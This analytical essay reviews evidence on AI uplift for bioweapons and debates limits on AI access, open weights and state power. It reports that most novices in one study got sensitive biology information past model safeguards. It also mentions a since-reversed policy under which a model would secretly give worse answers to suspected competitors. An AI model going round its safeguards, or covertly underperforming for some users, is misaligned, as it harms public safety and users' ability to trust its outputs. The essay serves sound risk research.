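AI helps novices a great deal on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost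 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work in biology. In a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the developers' filters against dangerous biology switched off. For eight weeks, the participants tried to complete five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials and with no instruction except safety training.

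Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed that sequence, a difference far too small to be meaningful. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and those with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

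So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore better evidence against a tenfold effect than against a twofold one. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the steps into one project or hide anything from the police.

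The result still surprised specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record had predicted. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent. Experts may forget how hard their field is for beginners, which is a reason to be careful with their claims that AI has made such work easy.

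The trial's result may also soon be out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning stage, before hands-on skill mattered, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. Lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the failure than the headline result suggests. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis makes greater uplift from newer models plausible, but measuring it would require a new trial.

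People with a biology degree may also be more important to watch than beginners, because they can recognise a bad answer, can ask a better question and have less left to learn. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on a computer themselves, and they let experts test many more designs. The trials with beginners tested neither of these capabilities. If such help lets a trained person make something worse than what already exists, it could make attacks more severe as well as more likely to succeed.

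### What developers report

AI companies test their models for these abilities before release. Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels, roughly help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones. It placed Claude Mythos 5 at the first level and below the second, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model could help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts.

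Anthropic reached these judgements about ability partly from tests on a computer and partly from experts' opinions. They don't include estimates of how many people would try or how many would die. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, and MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

Other developers report weaker evidence in the opposite direction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which Beam's developers compared their model with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Beginners planned, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and the report concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had few participants, one of them an extreme outlier, and the lack of a statistically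 significant difference between the models doesn't show that neither helps.

OpenAI's November 2026 tests of GPT-6.2 included an exercise in which the model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This is worth testing because a beginner's lack of practical skill would no longer matter if a model could run the laboratory equipment. But a simulated experiment can't go wrong in all the ways a real one can. Turner (2026) notes more generally in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that the results of such tests are still some distance from an estimate of real-world risk.

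### Plots in which attackers used AI

Attackers have begun to use AI for planning. Kempkey and colleagues list several cases from 2025, including the New Orleans truck attack, the Tesla Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas and the Palm Springs clinic bombing. Byman and Subrahmanian add the Delhi bombing that November. According to India's National Investigation Agency, the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives.

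All of these attackers used vehicles or explosives, as terrorists did before AI. Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that AI made the attacks deadlier. They cite a review by David Wells, who in September 2025 knew of no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise.

The one difference Kempkey and colleagues see between AI and a bomb-making manual is that AI can answer questions. It can give a plotter some of the help a human teacher would, without the risk that the teacher is an informer. This could raise the success rate a little and might also encourage people who would never have dared to approach an organisation. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, Kempkey and colleagues call a near-term rise in attempts or in success "a realistic possibility" (about 40 to 50 percent) and a rise in severity unlikely.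 They expect rises in attempts and success to become likely as AI agents improve, and a rise in severity to become a realistic possibility. These probabilities are for a rise of any size, whether 1 percent or a hundredfold.

Anthropic's records of misuse contain no clear case of a biological plot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse its investigators stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biology, and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts in response. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

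In hacking, by contrast, AI has plainly raised the success rate, because the entire attack takes place on computers, where AI can carry out the steps itself. Anthropic found that a lone activist, several groups of criminals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Hacking usually causes few deaths, since stealing a database doesn't kill anyone. If AI comes to control laboratory equipment as well as it controls software, it will start to raise the success rate of biological attacks in the same way.

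An AI company can see only what happens on its own servers, so its investigators can't see what people do with an open-weight model on a private computer. The absence of a known biological plot over the past two years is mildly reassuring, but it is weakest as evidence about the users who are hardest to observe.

### How a contagious weapon changes the severity

Attackers with ordinary weapons have to cause each death themselves. To kill more people, they need more bombs, more gunmen or more time before the police arrive, so a group's resources limit how many it can kill.

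A contagious pathogen spreads through the people it infects. What matters most is the reproduction number, $R$, the average number of people to whom each infected person passes the disease. If $R$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the total number of cases is about

$$\frac{\text{people infected at the start}}{1-R}$$

If each case infects 0.5 other people on average ($R$ = 0.5), an attack that infects 100 people leads to about 200 cases in total, and the toll still depends on how many people the attacker infects. If $R$ is 2, a single case can lead to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and to over a million new cases in the twentieth round. An attacker who infected ten times as many people at the start would reach that number only three or four rounds sooner. The final toll then depends mainly on how contagious and lethal the disease is, how many people are immune, and how well governments respond.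 A few people could therefore, in principle, cause as many deaths as a government with an army.

Past biological attacks by non-state groups killed few people, but the deadly ones mostly used agents that hardly spread from person to person. The low death toll is therefore weak evidence about an attack with a contagious agent. The low rates of attempts and success are better evidence, because the reasons for them, such as lack of motive and the difficulty of the work, also apply to contagious agents.

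### An estimate for open-weight models

One of the few attempts to put a number on the danger is *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), a post on LessWrong. It compares two situations. In one, developers release the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs to make biological weapons. In the other, only closed models with good safeguards have that ability. The post puts the difference at somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which it takes to have killed about 30 million people. Using 0.1 percent exactly gives

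$$0.001 \times 30{,}000{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ expected deaths a year}$$

The post gives a figure of about 100,000. With a toll of 30 million, that requires an added chance of 0.33 percent, which is more than most people would understand by "somewhat more" than 0.1 percent. Some of the gap may come from worse cases that this simple multiplication leaves out. The post mentions that a few pandemics could be much deadlier than COVID-19, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

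Rummel's figures for killing by governments average about 1.9 million deaths a year. The estimate for open-weight models is 1.6 to 5 percent of that. A COVID-sized attack would need a yearly chance of more than 6 percent to match Rummel's average. But since 1989, governments have killed only about 20,000 civilians a year by direct violence, on a rough reading of the Uppsala data, and the open-weight estimate is 1.5 to 5 times that. The open-weight estimate is also an added risk, whereas both government figures are totals.

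The 0.1 percent is a judgement, and by the post's own account it depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. A commenter doubted that there are enough of them. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for cheap ways in which terrorists could do great damage, and it drew plenty of ideas, yet hardly anyone carries out attacks of that kind. The reply was that the estimate needs only a few slightly competent attempts. The arithmetic supports this, since 33 biological attacks in fifty years is about two every three years, and at that rate an added 0.1 percent a year would need only one attempt in 660 to start a pandemic. However, few of those 33 attackers had anything that could spread, so there were fewer relevant attempts, and a larger share of them would have to succeed.

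Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent at first and 0.2 percent after the forecasters learned that AI had barely helped beginners in the laboratory. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the group without AI completed the core tasks, they raised their median from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk.

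That increase of 0.4 percentage points is of the same order as the LessWrong estimate, but it also includes laboratory accidents and outbreaks far smaller than COVID-19. The expected toll would be much lower if most of the added outbreaks killed closer to 100,000 people than 30 million, and the two estimates don't establish how deadly they would be.

### What defences do to the estimate

Different defences lower different terms of the formula. Safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders lower the success rate. Detection, vaccines and treatment lower the severity, and if they are good enough they may also lower the attempt rate, since fewer people will try to use a weapon that is unlikely to work.

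*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* suggests that developers could cut the risk from open-weight models by half or two-thirds by leaving dangerous virology out of the training data. Some risk would remain because somebody could later train the model on the missing material. Companies that make DNA to order could also screen orders and check customers' identities. The post argues that much stricter screening could eliminate most of the risk as long as AI helps only with known weapons. Once AI can help invent new ones, screening is likely to catch much less.

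The table applies these reductions to the higher estimate of 100,000 deaths. The last row adds an illustrative assumption that better detection and faster vaccines halve a pandemic's death toll.

| Defences in place | Term that changes | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 100,000 |
| Developers filter the training data | Success rate | 33,000 to 50,000 |
| Also strict screening of DNA orders | Success rate | Under 17,000 to 25,000 |
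| Also better detection and vaccines | Severity | Under 8,000 to 12,500 |

The multiplication is correct only if the defences fail independently. A person skilled enough to retrain a filtered model may also be better than average at getting round the screening, in which case the combined reduction would be smaller than the multiplication gives. However, defences against disease help whatever the cause of an outbreak, and natural epidemics kill people every year.

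Early detection matters because outbreaks grow quickly. With $R$ at 2, health officials who notice an outbreak three rounds of infection earlier face an eighth as many new cases and have a better chance of tracing them all. Vaccines take longer to help. COVID-19 killed millions even though the first vaccines were ready within a year, so an estimate of 30 million deaths already allows for a vaccine that fast. A vaccine would lower that estimate only if it arrived sooner.

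These defences work best against small groups. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme has its own laboratories and suppliers, so other governments mostly have to deter it.

### Whether small attacks would come first

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that the public would get a warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues as follows:

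1. Most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero.
2. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so that an anthrax mailing kills two people instead of one.
3. Governments rarely act before a disaster but react strongly afterwards, as they did after 11 September 2001.
4. So a small AI-assisted attack would lead to severe restrictions well before anybody could carry out a huge one.

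Alexander concludes from this that people who worry about AI should give their honest prediction about open-weight models but not use their political influence to seek a ban. He expects that they would fail to get one, and that the first small attack would lead to a ban anyway. He makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning.

Alexander himself says the weak point is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI improves very fast, so there might be no attempt between the time when AI doubles the effect of an attack and the time when it multiplies it a thousandfold. As a rough estimate, if attempts come at random at the past rate of 0.66 a year, the chance of none is $e^{-0.66}$, or about 52 percent, over one year and 27 percent over two. The chance of no *deadly* attempt is higher, because most past attacks killed nobody and doubling their effect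 would not have changed that.

Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it tripled the rate, the chance of two years without an attempt would fall to about 2 percent. He also expects AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments anyway. Such hacking already happens, but only a fairly far-sighted government would respond to stolen data by restricting AI help with biology.

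Alexander's second step also assumes that attacks become deadlier gradually. That is reasonable for poisons and anthrax, where more skill means a few more victims. But contagious diseases have a threshold that depends on $R$, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak fades if $R is just below 1 and can spread around the world if $R$ is well above 1, so the first successful attack with a contagious disease could also be the catastrophe. Any warning would have to come from failed attempts or from attacks with other weapons. The attackers of 2025 used AI, and 14 people died in New Orleans, yet governments did not ban open-weight models. Alexander could fairly answer that AI added almost nothing to those attacks and that people fear anthrax more than they fear a truck.

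Even a strong reaction might come too late for open-weight models, because a ban can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. A ban after the first attack would still prevent the release of models good enough for a large attack, but only if no such model was already in circulation.

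People can also get more out of old weights over time by retraining them on new material or connecting them to better tools. And a ban would need to cover more than one country, since the best open-weight models come from China. Alexander's plan is safest if the step from small attacks to very large ones takes several generations of models, and if the government of every country that releases open-weight models reacts to the first attack.

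## What the death tolls imply for decisions about access to AI

Limiting who can use the most capable AI could prevent some attacks by small groups, but it could also make it easier for a government to oppress or kill people. Whether the limit is worth having depends on how much it changes each danger. Past death tolls don't measure either change, because governments and terrorists will both exist with or without the limit.

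### How a limit can save lives even if states are the greater danger

Suppose, hypothetically, that without limits on access to AI, state abuse of AI would kill an average of 1,000,000 people a year and AI misuse would kill 100,000. A limit that prevented 40 percent of the deaths from misuse would save 40,000 people a year. If it also increased deaths from state abuse by 1 percent, 10,000 more people would die. The limit would then save 30,000 lives a year on balance, even though governments would kill ten times as many people as everyone else without it. If it instead increased deaths from state abuse by 6 percent, governments would kill 60,000 more people, and the limit would lead to a net increase of 20,000 deaths a year.

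| Invented yearly deaths | No limit | Limit, state abuse 1% worse | Limit, state abuse 6% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| State abuse | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Misuse | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 1,100,000 | 1,070,000 | 1,120,000 |

The two effects cancel out when

$$\text{rise in state abuse} = \frac{\text{deaths from misuse}}{\text{deaths from state abuse}} \times \text{share of misuse prevented}$$

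which here is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percent. So the ratio between the two dangers does matter. If governments with AI were 326 times as deadly as non-state groups with AI, a rise of just 0.12 percent in state abuse would cancel the benefit. Critics of centralised control are right that a large gap makes even a slight increase in the danger from governments costly. But the formula needs the ratio for a world with advanced AI, and the historical ratio is a guide to that only if the old cases are the right reference class.

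Existing estimates don't settle whether limiting access to AI would save lives overall. A limit that prevented all of the roughly 30,000 yearly deaths in the LessWrong estimate for open-weight models would still increase total deaths if it raised state killing by more than 1.6 percent of Rummel's yearly average, or by more than 150 percent of the rate since 1989. Nobody can measure a 1.6 percent change in the risk of tyranny, so it is more practical to ask what a particular rule would let a government do that it couldn't do otherwise.

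### The same comparison in the debate about guns

Opponents of gun control have long used the death tolls of governments in much the same way. The American gun-rights scholar David Kopel made the fullest version of the comparison in *Guns Kill People, and Tyrants with Gun Monopolies Kill the Most* (2021). He asked how many American lives would have been saved if the United States had had Europe's gun homicide rate. In 1990, a bad year for American crime, the rate was 5.57 per 100,000 people in the United States and 0.92 in Europe. Kopel applied the difference to the American population in every year of the twentieth century and got 745,162 extra deaths. He made this estimate deliberately high by assuming that no killer would have switched to another weapon and that guns never prevented a crime. By his count, European governments murdered 87.1 million people, about 117 times as many.

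Reason's *Gun Control Puts Your Life at Risk* uses the same figures to conclude that strict gun control is about a hundred times as deadly as lax gun control. The reasoning has these steps:

1. America's lax gun laws cost it at most about 745,000 lives in a century.
2. European governments murdered 87.1 million people in the same century.
3. Governments that plan mass murder disarm their victims first, because armed people are harder to kill.
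4. No country can be sure that it will stay democratic.
5. So a country that disarms its citizens accepts a much larger danger than the one it removes.

Most of the 87.1 million comes from Rummel's Soviet figure of 61.9 million, which greatly overstates deaths in the camps. Replacing the camp deaths with a high estimate from the archives lowers the European total to about 53 million. Even with this correction, the European total is about 70 times the number of American deaths.

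The more important number is how many of these people would have lived if private citizens had owned more guns. Preventing only 0.9 percent of the 87.1 million murders, or 1.4 percent of 53 million, would offset all 745,000 American deaths.

Kopel gives real examples of armed people saving lives. Prisoners at Sobibor and Treblinka took weapons from their guards and revolted, and the Germans closed both extermination camps. The Bielski partisans, with 149 fighters in the forests of Belarus, sheltered about a thousand other Jews. During the Armenian genocide, armed resistance helped more than 200,000 Christians escape from the Ottoman Empire to Russia. In the Nuba Mountains of Sudan in the 1990s, poorly supplied rebels held off a government campaign that might have wiped out their people.

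But the European rescues saved thousands of people, and arms would have had to save hundreds of thousands. The economist David Henderson, who thinks more guns would have helped, suggested in Econlib (2023) that they might have saved "a few extra thousand lives, or maybe more" in the Holocaust. A reader replied that reprisals could easily have killed more people than the guns saved. After Czech resistance fighters killed the Nazi official Reinhard Heydrich, the Germans destroyed the village of Lidice and sentenced 1,327 Czechs to death.

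Kopel argued the point with the Holocaust historian Alan Steinweis in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Alan Steinweis's bad history*. Steinweis noted that Jews made up less than 1 percent of Germany's population and faced a police state that most Germans supported or tolerated. The Germans used an average of about 2,090 men a day against the Warsaw Ghetto uprising, while they and their allies had some 300 divisions in the field. Kopel conceded that ten times as many armed Jews "would not have shut down the Holocaust", but thought they would have shortened the war. The New Republic also notes that Jews fought back in almost every occupied country, but it still took the Allied armies to defeat Hitler.

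Steinweis also asked what Europe's anti-Semites would have done with guns of their own. Kopel answered that the Nazis armed their helpers anyway. He added that a rifle in every home would have made Poland and France more like Yugoslavia, where 150,000 partisans tied down 30 Axis divisions. But the war killed about a million people in Yugoslavia, and rival Yugoslav armed groups murdered many of them.

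Kopel's better argument is that an armed public deters would-be tyrants from trying, which a list of rescues would not show. The main test is the Soviet Union, which accounts for about 70 percent of the European deaths, and it counts against him. Russia was full of weapons after the First World War. Tens of thousands of armed peasants rose against the Bolsheviks in Tambov province in 1920 and 1921, and the Red Army crushed them. Kopel himself notes that Luxembourg and the Netherlands have almost completely disarmed their citizens since 1945 and have stayed free. He also observes that tyrants confiscate guns, which shows that they find armed subjects a nuisance but not that the guns would have stopped them.

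People who take up arms against a government can also become mass killers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Data on Mass Murder by Government in the 20th Century* (2022) lists the tolls behind Kopel's article. Its world total of 212,981,000 nearly matches Rummel's 2005 total of 212 million, although Kopel's figure for communist China is about 14 million higher than Rummel's revised one and he leaves out many smaller cases. Kopel also counts about 4.5 million people killed by armed movements that no other state recognised as governments at the time: the Chinese communists before 1949, the warlords and Renamo. This toll is six times the number of deaths he attributes to America's gun laws.

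Evidence from more recent uprisings doesn't favour arming civilians either. Chenoweth and Perkoski's *States are Far Less Likely to Engage in Mass Violence Against Nonviolent Uprisings* examines 308 popular uprisings since 1955. Governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in 92 of the 135 violent uprisings (68 percent) and in 40 of the 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 percent). Some of this difference must arise because people take up arms against the most brutal governments. But Chenoweth and Perkoski also offer a plausible explanation for why nonviolence itself would reduce killing: soldiers are more willing to disobey an order to fire on people who don't threaten them.

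This evidence makes it unlikely that private guns would have prevented even 1 percent of the killing in Europe, though nobody can rule it out. Comparing 745,000 with 87.1 million doesn't help settle the question.

### Where AI is like a gun

Most people would do no harm with a gun or a powerful AI model, and limits on either restrict law-abiding people more than criminals. Germany's democratic Weimar Republic registered gun owners, and by Kopel's account the Nazis used the lists to disarm their opponents as soon as they took power. If AI companies record what customers ask in order to catch bioterrorists, a later government could similarly use those records to identify its critics.

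Kopel writes that a person or group wishing to murder millions "has no practical means to do so". That is true of people with guns, and his comparison of private killing with killing by governments depends on it. It would stop being true if AI helped a small group make a contagious weapon, and deaths from private killing could then approach those caused by governments.

A gun is also more useful for resistance than a pathogen, because its owner can threaten a policeman without endangering the neighbours and his own family, as a home-made epidemic would. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares unrestricted access to advanced AI with giving 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. Cold War strategists found it hard to keep deterrence stable even between two nuclear powers.

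Wroe's image leaves out how wide access to AI can help people protect each other. A programmer who uses AI to find a flaw in widely used software can publish a repair that protects all its users, whereas one person's rifle doesn't make anyone else's house harder to break into.

### The case against limits

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote an early and influential version of this case. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper whose authors, several of them connected to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps licences to build them. He argued as follows:

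1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it will never serve a harmful purpose.
2. So the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself from the public and offer a narrow, filtered service.
3. People with the full model can then do far more than people with the service, including build better models faster.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get the full model, by theft, bribery or a job at the right company.
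5. The model will therefore reach ruthless people anyway, and the public will have nothing comparable with which to defend itself.

He worried about enforcing the rule as much as about the rule itself. People can train models on the same chips they use for computer games, so he thought a government would have to watch everyone's computers to control training. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses of AI, secure places such as chemical laboratories, and punish people who do harm.

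Howard's fear about limits on access to AI is realistic mainly if a few criminals and spies can get a model but ordinary researchers can't. If stolen models spread easily, many people will have them and the companies won't hold power alone for long. If the models are hard to steal, the limits will keep them from most terrorists.

Other parts of his essay are also dated. He pointed out that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford to train GPT-4, which cost about $100 million. He also used a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent to support waiting. That forecast is hard to defend after the three years of progress since then.

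Training a frontier model cost billions of dollars by July 2026, when the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski took up the same theme in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a handful of companies decide who may do research on the best systems. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the decision should never have been the company's to make.

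Konwinski blames cost and commercial incentives for most of the concentration, so most of it would exist without any safety rule, and only the part that a rule adds counts against the rule. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, enough computing power to work at the frontier, and access to the best models for scientists outside the companies. That would let more people find a company's mistakes without requiring anyone to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Konwinski himself says the answer is not "openness at all costs".

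Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further in *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026. He wants everyone to have superintelligence so that people check one another, as they do in a democracy. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage even with a weak case, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also writes that, historically, hopes for a benevolent absolute power have not led to "safe or positive outcomes". He has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Meta released the weights of a new model at the same time and promised more.

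Zuckerberg argues that misuse is manageable because the police and the army will always have more computing power than criminals, and so get more out of the same models. But a tyrannical government would have the same advantage over its citizens. If that advantage is enough to defeat terrorists, it could also defeat dissidents, even if everyone had the same model. His essay is more convincing about a takeover by one company or one AI system, because other companies have computing power on a similar scale. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that the essay treats safety as a question of who has AI and neglects whether anyone can control it.

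### The case that only limits will work

The opposing argument starts from weapons that are offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with them is far cheaper or easier than defending against them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on LessWrong, holds that advanced AI would make such weapons cheap. Its author and people who agree with it reject each of the alternatives to limits on access:

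- Defence fails because attackers can choose the weakest point. Releasing two epidemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. Defenders also have to be ready for every possible weapon, and one that they can't stop is enough.
- Deterrence works among a few governments that want to survive. With thousands of armed groups, some will want to use their weapons and others will misjudge a rival.
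- Control of materials works for nuclear bombs, which need rare and expensive ingredients. If a future weapon needed only ordinary laboratory supplies, the authorities would have to inspect every laboratory on Earth, which could be more intrusive than limiting AI.

Training also gets cheaper every year, so a government that waits will have to watch more and more people. The post predicts that the United States and China will take over the leading AI companies and stop everyone else from building anything comparable. It calls this "probably ok", because AI would create so much wealth that a few mildly generous rulers could give everyone a good life at little cost to themselves.

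The reasoning about defence is strong if a cheap, unstoppable weapon exists. The usual candidate is mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror images of normal organisms' molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody has made such bacteria, and nobody knows how much AI would shorten the work. Supporters of the argument accept that, for weapons defenders can stop, better defences would let the public safely use more capable AI. The argument therefore supports limits on AI that can design an unstoppable weapon. It is much less persuasive for AI that helps with well-known pathogens, because DNA screening and vaccines can do a lot against them.

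The claim that rulers would be generous has the same problems as Herd's version of it. A commenter on the post replied that many powerful people enjoy dominating others more than helping them. The commenter argued that firearms brought democracy by allowing a peasant to shoot a knight, and that cheap offensive weapons would again protect people from rulers. That history is doubtful, because guns also equipped the armies of absolute monarchs, and most European peasants didn't get the vote until centuries after firearms were invented. But the commenter is right that a monopoly held by two governments would increase state power enormously, far more than an ordinary licensing law would.

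Some who expect a monopoly therefore want to spread control over the AI rather than the AI itself. A legislature could vote on what a few very powerful systems may do, much as it decides what an army may do without arming every citizen.

### What each measure would give a government

People use "centralisation" for measures that have little in common. Governments will have advanced AI under all of them, because they can buy it, build it, order a company to supply it, or download it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it. So a measure makes a government more dangerous mainly if it deprives the government's opponents of AI, gives officials power over developers, or lets officials see what people do with AI.

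| Measure | What the government gains | Likely addition to its power to kill or repress |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early knowledge of new models | Small |
| Liability for harm | Very little, since courts act after the event | Close to none |
| Limits on open weights | Fewer private systems outside its reach | Uncertain, and possibly negative abroad |
| Licensing | A say in who may build AI | Moderate |
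| Single national project | Sole control of the strongest AI | Large |

Testing gives a government little that it couldn't have a few weeks later, as long as officials can't delay a release indefinitely or use the tests to punish a company they dislike. Testing is also compatible with openness. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them. Zuckerberg's alternative to a fixed review would give the government more than testing does. He wants companies to provide versions of new models that are still in training, along with engineers, so that the government can protect critical systems and perhaps have "some period of advantage". The government could also use that period to attack.

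Critics of centralisation favour liability over other measures. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X in September that the prospect of paying for harm already gives companies a strong reason to be careful. That is sensible for ordinary harms, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed 30 million people, and once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one costs its owners nothing more. Howard would rather punish the person who misuses a tool than its maker, but punishment can't deter an attacker who expects to die.

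Limits on open weights can both help and hinder repressive governments. A dissident who runs a model on a private computer doesn't have to trust a company that the police could order to hand over its records. A limit means dissidents won't have that protection with future models, but it also denies free copies of those models to foreign police forces. A company that sells access through its own servers can refuse to serve a dictator or notice what the dictator is doing, though it has less freedom to refuse its own government.

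Stopping a few developers from publishing weights requires no surveillance of the public, but finding models that people have already downloaded requires extensive searches of private computers. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights in tiers, with more openness where tests show that the risks are manageable. They also note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so a rule in one country will leave gaps. If Alexander is right that the first small attack would bring a ban anyway, it is better to write the rule beforehand, since a frightened legislature is less likely to protect private computers from searches.

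Under licensing, officials decide who may develop the strongest AI. Howard warned that a licensing board could become "the most powerful group in the world", and that established companies would try to capture it. A president could also threaten a company's licence to make it stop serving a critic or build a surveillance tool. But a board that must publish its reasons, apply written technical tests and answer to a court has much less room to abuse its power than a minister with discretion.

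A single national project adds more to the risk of killing by governments than any other arrangement within one country. It would have security advantages, since there would be fewer copies of each model to steal and no rival companies racing one another. But a leader who took control of it would face no other AI of similar strength, and its secrecy would make hidden loyalties in its models harder to find. A joint project of the great powers would add even more to the risk, and Caplan's warning about world government would then apply.

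A critic of a national project can therefore support testing and liability without contradiction. Someone who fears bioterrorism does not need to defend a national project, since limiting the release of a few dangerous models would address much of that danger.

### Whether a strong state reduces killing

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that concentrated force saves lives. He wrote that people without a common power over them attack one another for gain, out of fear and for reputation, and that a sovereign strong enough to punish everyone removes most of these reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker tried to quantify this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In 27 stateless societies, he found an average of 524 war deaths a year for every 100,000 people. Rummel's figure of 1.9 million murders a year, in a world that averaged roughly 2.7 billion people, comes to about 70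 per 100,000. By these figures, life in the twentieth century was safer than life without a state, even with the killings under Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

Anthropologists dispute Pinker's figures. R. Brian Ferguson argued in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the prehistoric burial sites in Pinker's data include too many places known for violence. Critics of the figures for living societies add that settlers did some of the killing recorded among the Aché of Paraguay. Many of these societies had also encountered colonists, guns and new diseases before anyone counted their dead. The average could be several times too high. Evidence from Europe is stronger. Murder rates there fell from tens per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one today, while states were taking control of private violence.

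The destruction of a state can also expose people to killers. According to a reader's summary at Econlib, the historian Timothy Snyder argues that the Holocaust was deadliest where invaders had destroyed the state. Almost all of Denmark's Jews survived, while the Germans and their helpers killed nearly all the Jews who remained in Estonia. Another reader names Hungary as a counterexample. It still had a government when most of its Jews died, and its officials helped to deport them.

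None of this implies that a state needs a monopoly on advanced AI. Hobbes's argument requires a government that can overpower private groups, and modern governments already can. A country whose citizens use open-weight models still has police, courts and an army, so it isn't much like a society without a state. The argument would support strict limits on access if AI gave small groups offence-dominant weapons, which could do enormous harm before the police could act.

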